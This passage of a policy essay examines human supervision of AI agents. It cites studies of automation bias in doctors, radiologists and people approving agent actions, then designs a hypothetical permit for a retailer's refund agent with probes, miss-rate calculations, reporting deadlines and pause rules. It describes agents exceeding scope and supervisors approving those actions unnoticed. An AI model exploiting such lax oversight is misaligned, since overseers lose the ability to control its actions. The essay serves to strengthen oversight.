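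People caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a second layer of checking will catch most of what the first one misses.

People without a software background did better in a simpler task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 of them to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time.

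That figure includes some harmless choices. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding the phone call, the share falls to 32%. This group includes 12 people who let the assistant read private messages and 12 who let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

Yan also tested a version in which an AI model allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved 46% of the excessive actions. Filtering out routine requests may save time without making people more sceptical of the rest, although a session of about 11 minutes is too short to show whether filtering reduces fatigue.

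### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical trials show that expertise and training help less than one might expect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

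Doctors who received only correct advice scored 85% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss in them was about 28 points. The doctors could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

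Radiologists were more experienced with their task but faced a similar problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

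These experiments probably overstate how often doctors accept bad advice in a clinic, where they can examine the patient and have more at stake. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. The notes were almost indistinguishable, so the doctors were apparently not just adopting what the chatbot wrote. But the trial did not plant errors, so it cannot show how many the doctors would have caught.

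Better design can help supervisors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six cases with three planted errors. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. A signal like this could mislead a supervisor if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

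Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that showing the reasons for a recommendation does not consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in wrong advice. Developers should therefore have to measure whether their explanations help supervisors catch errors.

### What does a 97% approval rate prove?

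Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reported an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful person would approve, so the high rate alone does not prove that users have stopped reading the requests. The rise could mean that users pay less attention, or that the agent makes fewer bad requests.

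Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and five of them are out of scope. A supervisor who rejected only those five would approve 99.95% of the actions, while one who approved everything without looking would approve 100%. A regulator could not reliably tell the two supervisors apart from their approval rates.

Other evidence does suggest that users are not paying attention. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are willing to object when a question seems worth considering, though some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than danger. The falling detection rate in Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

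Developers also admit to approving agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 64% said they often did this for at least one of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. Reviewing code is no substitute for checking actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

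Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The two groups may differ in other ways, although the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions. The sample was not representative, and developers may misjudge their own behavior.

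Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners consider an action's risk and scope, whether it fits the task, and where the agent is running. Quick approval can therefore be sensible when an agent works on a disposable copy of files. A regulator needs to know what the supervisor missed, and finding out requires probes or a search of the logs.

### A permit for an invented test

An online retailer applies to test an agent that answers customers' emails, issues refunds of up to $100, and rebooks deliveries with three named couriers. The agent may open only the records of the customer it is dealing with. It takes 10,000 actions a day, each of which waits for a supervisor's approval. One action in 2,000 is out of scope, and supervisors miss 20% of these:

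**10,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.20 = 1 uncaught action a day**

A 20% miss rate is optimistic given the experiments. At the 40% rate in Yan's study, two out-of-scope actions a day would get through, and at the 86% rate in Anthropic's, more than four would.

The regulator decides that one a day is too many, and allows one every four days. The retailer could meet this limit in any of three ways:

- reduce the supervisors' miss rate to 5%
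- cut the agent's work to 2,500 actions a day
- improve the agent so that it leaves its scope only once in 8,000 actions

The choice is useful because a retailer that cannot find better supervisors can still run a smaller test. A retailer might instead decide to reduce the miss rate and have to prove the reduction before the test starts.

It can use probes. Software makes them much safer than they would be on a road, because the developer can display a false request without connecting it to any real action. If supervisors missed 5% of failures, their chance of catching 59 independent probes in a row would be:

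**0.95^59 = 0.048, or just under 5%**

If supervisors catch all 59 probes, the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5%. Supervisors who miss 20% would have about two chances in a million of passing. Good supervisors who miss only 2% would have a 30% chance. That would rise to 44% if the regulator allowed one miss in 93 probes.

The probes must resemble the agent's actual failures. In Yan's study, only seven of 34 people approved an unrequested public post, while 30 approved the phone call. A retailer that tested only glaring violations, such as a $5,000 refund, would overestimate how well its supervisors catch failures. It should include refunds to the wrong customer and records opened without good reason, and spread the probes across supervisors and times of day. It should also repeat them whenever it installs a new model, because the new model may fail in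 different ways.

### Choosing and checking the supervisors

Ten supervisors, each handling 1,000 requests in six hours at the screen, would have about 22 seconds for each request. The permit could require that they:

- know the retailer's refund and privacy rules, and pass a test on the agent's limits
- face three probes a day in total, so that the retailer collects 60 every 20 working days
- take a break after a set number of requests, chosen by comparing their miss rates early and late in a session
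- work on one queue at a time, unless new probes show that they can manage more
- can stop the agent without asking a manager

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers are usually experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. The retailer's supervisors need some subject expertise and some training in AI failures, because an experienced refund clerk will spot a suspicious claim but may not expect the agent to confuse two customers with the same name.

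Other things are worth measuring besides a supervisor's record on probes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring the quality and speed of interventions, the mental load on the overseer, and how well things recover afterwards. For example, a supervisor who refuses a bad refund but leaves the customer waiting for a week has only partly resolved the case.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight needs. It proposes rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate friction to the software. For example, the retailer could make a supervisor select the order that justifies a refund before she can approve it. This is a position paper, not an experiment, so the retailer should use probes to check that such a step does more than slow people down.

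### What the retailer would report

| Event | Deadline for telling the regulator | What else the retailer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or irreversible effect on an outsider, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger | 24 hours | Pause the agent and tell the outsider within the same 24 hours |
| Smaller effect that the retailer can reverse, such as cancelling the wrong delivery | Five days | Reverse it and tell the outsider |
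| Out-of-scope action that somebody stopped | Monthly | Describe the cause |
| No incident | Monthly | Report actions by type, refusals, missed probes and supervisors' hours |

The deadlines start when the retailer discovers the event. The permit would also require the retailer to search each day's log within a week, so that it could not postpone the deadlines by discovering events slowly.

The retailer would need software to search the approved actions for suspicious patterns, such as a refund without a complaint or a record opened without an email from that customer. People could then review the matches. Reading a random sample would not be enough. With one uncaught action in about 10,000 approved ones, a reviewer who read 100 a day would find one only about every 100 days. The search and a telephone line for complaints should continue for 90 days after the test ends.

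### When the test would stop

The test would pause automatically after any serious effect on an outsider or if a report was overdue. The permit also needs a rule for smaller failures. At the permitted rate of one uncaught action every four working days, the retailer should expect five in 20 working days. The test would pause if the retailer found ten or more in that period.

| Supervisors' true miss rate | Share of uncaught actions that the log search finds | Expected number found in 20 days | Chance of a pause |
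|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 5 | 3% |
| 20% | All | 20 | More than 99% |
| 20% | Half | 10 | 54% |

These chances assume that failures happen independently at a constant average rate. A fixed threshold works better here than it did for crashes in a test fleet, because the agent produces enough events in a month to distinguish good supervision from bad. The last row shows how much the rule depends on the log search. If the retailer finds only half of its uncaught actions, a test with four times the permitted failure rate has an almost even chance of continuing.

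To restart the test, the retailer would have to explain what caused the failures and show that it had corrected the cause. Supervisors who had missed the failures would have to pass the probes again.

A successful test could lead to lighter conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at set points, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals once an agent has shown it is reliable.

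The retailer might first stop requiring supervisors to approve delivery-date lookups. By the formula for a clean record, 60,000 lookups without an out-of-scope action would support a failure rate below one in 20,000. Somebody would have to check the logs for all 60,000, since supervisors who never refused a request could simply have been approving everything. Refunds would need their own record, because reliable date lookups are weak evidence that the system can handle payments reliably.

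### Who would grant and enforce the permit?

A licensing body could examine the application before the test. In 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they test their models before release and report harmful incidents. Licensing a whole company would be simpler than issuing a permit for each test, but the same company might run one test with excellent supervisors and another with hardly any, so the body would still have to examine individual tests.

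Ben Green proposes a related check on governments' own use of algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Applying this check to the retailer would rightly place the burden of proof on the company, but a public review of every small commercial test would be excessive.

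During the test, an outside auditor could search the logs and choose some of the probes. If the regulator assigned the auditor and set the fee, the retailer could not choose a lenient auditor.

An embedded evaluator would go further by working inside the developer during the test, with continuing access to its staff and logs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. An embedded evaluator could notice that half the supervisors were off sick one day, which an annual auditor would probably never learn. But evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them, so evaluators should rotate and report directly to the regulator. This arrangement makes more sense for a company testing powerful agents on the open internet than for a retailer testing an agent that issues $100 refunds.

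### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of inspectors

Supervision could cost more than the agent saves. If each of the ten supervisors costs the retailer $320 a day, approval adds 32 cents to every action, not counting probes, log searches and audits. A small company might end the project because of these costs.

Part of the answer is to match the conditions to the risk. With the same failure and miss rates, an agent that takes 100 actions a day would get one out-of-scope action past its supervisor every 100 days. If its actions were also easy to reverse, a regulator could reasonably require only a log, a spending limit and incident reports. Tests that are large or could do serious damage would incur the full cost, but that cost should fall as the agent's record justifies letting it take routine actions without approval. If proper supervision is still too expensive, weakening it would not make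 the test safer.

Developers will also object to showing outsiders their logs, which may contain trade secrets and customers' private messages. But the regulator does not need to hold all the logs. The retailer could send it totals, probe results and incident reports, and an auditor could read the underlying logs on the retailer's premises. Developers have a weaker case for keeping the miss rate secret, because a competitor cannot copy an agent by learning how often its supervisors make mistakes.

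Publishing the number of refusals could discourage supervisors from refusing, just as publishing takeover counts can discourage takeovers. The regulator should therefore judge the agent by every out-of-scope action in its logs, whether or not anyone stopped it.

A shortage of qualified inspectors is harder to fix. Few people understand both AI agents and the work the agents do, and developers can usually pay them more than a government can. However, much of the inspection does not require both kinds of knowledge. A former refund manager could judge whether a refund was proper, and a statistician could check the probes without knowing how the model works. The regulator would need software specialists mainly to test the log search and to confirm that the agent cannot act before somebody approves. It could also limit permits to the number its staff can inspect, though developers would then have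 to wait.

### Does a human supervisor give false comfort?

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies still make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, which gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm.

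The experiments with AI agents support his first point, and Yan also found something like the false sense of security. One group of participants wrote their own rules for when the assistant could act, when it had to ask and when it must never act. They mostly chose "ask", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. They let through more of these actions than people who decided everything case by case, but felt just as much in control.

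The invented permit addresses part of this criticism, because the retailer gets no credit under it for employing supervisors until they have caught the probes. If they cannot, the retailer has to run a smaller test, improve the agent or give up. Some systems should fail at this stage, because having a person approve requests does not make a test acceptable when the action is irreversible and people cannot tell good requests from bad ones.

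Probes test supervisors only on failures that somebody thought of. Supervisors who catch every wrong refund may still miss a new kind of mistake, which is a reason to begin with small sums and reversible actions even when the probe results are excellent.

Responsibility also needs to stay with the retailer. A supervisor who decides on 1,000 requests a day will eventually approve one she should have refused, and it would be easy to blame her for it, as happened after Tempe. The permit should make the retailer liable to the customer whether or not a supervisor clicked "approve". The retailer sets her workload and can slow the agent down, so it is better able than she is to prevent the next mistake.
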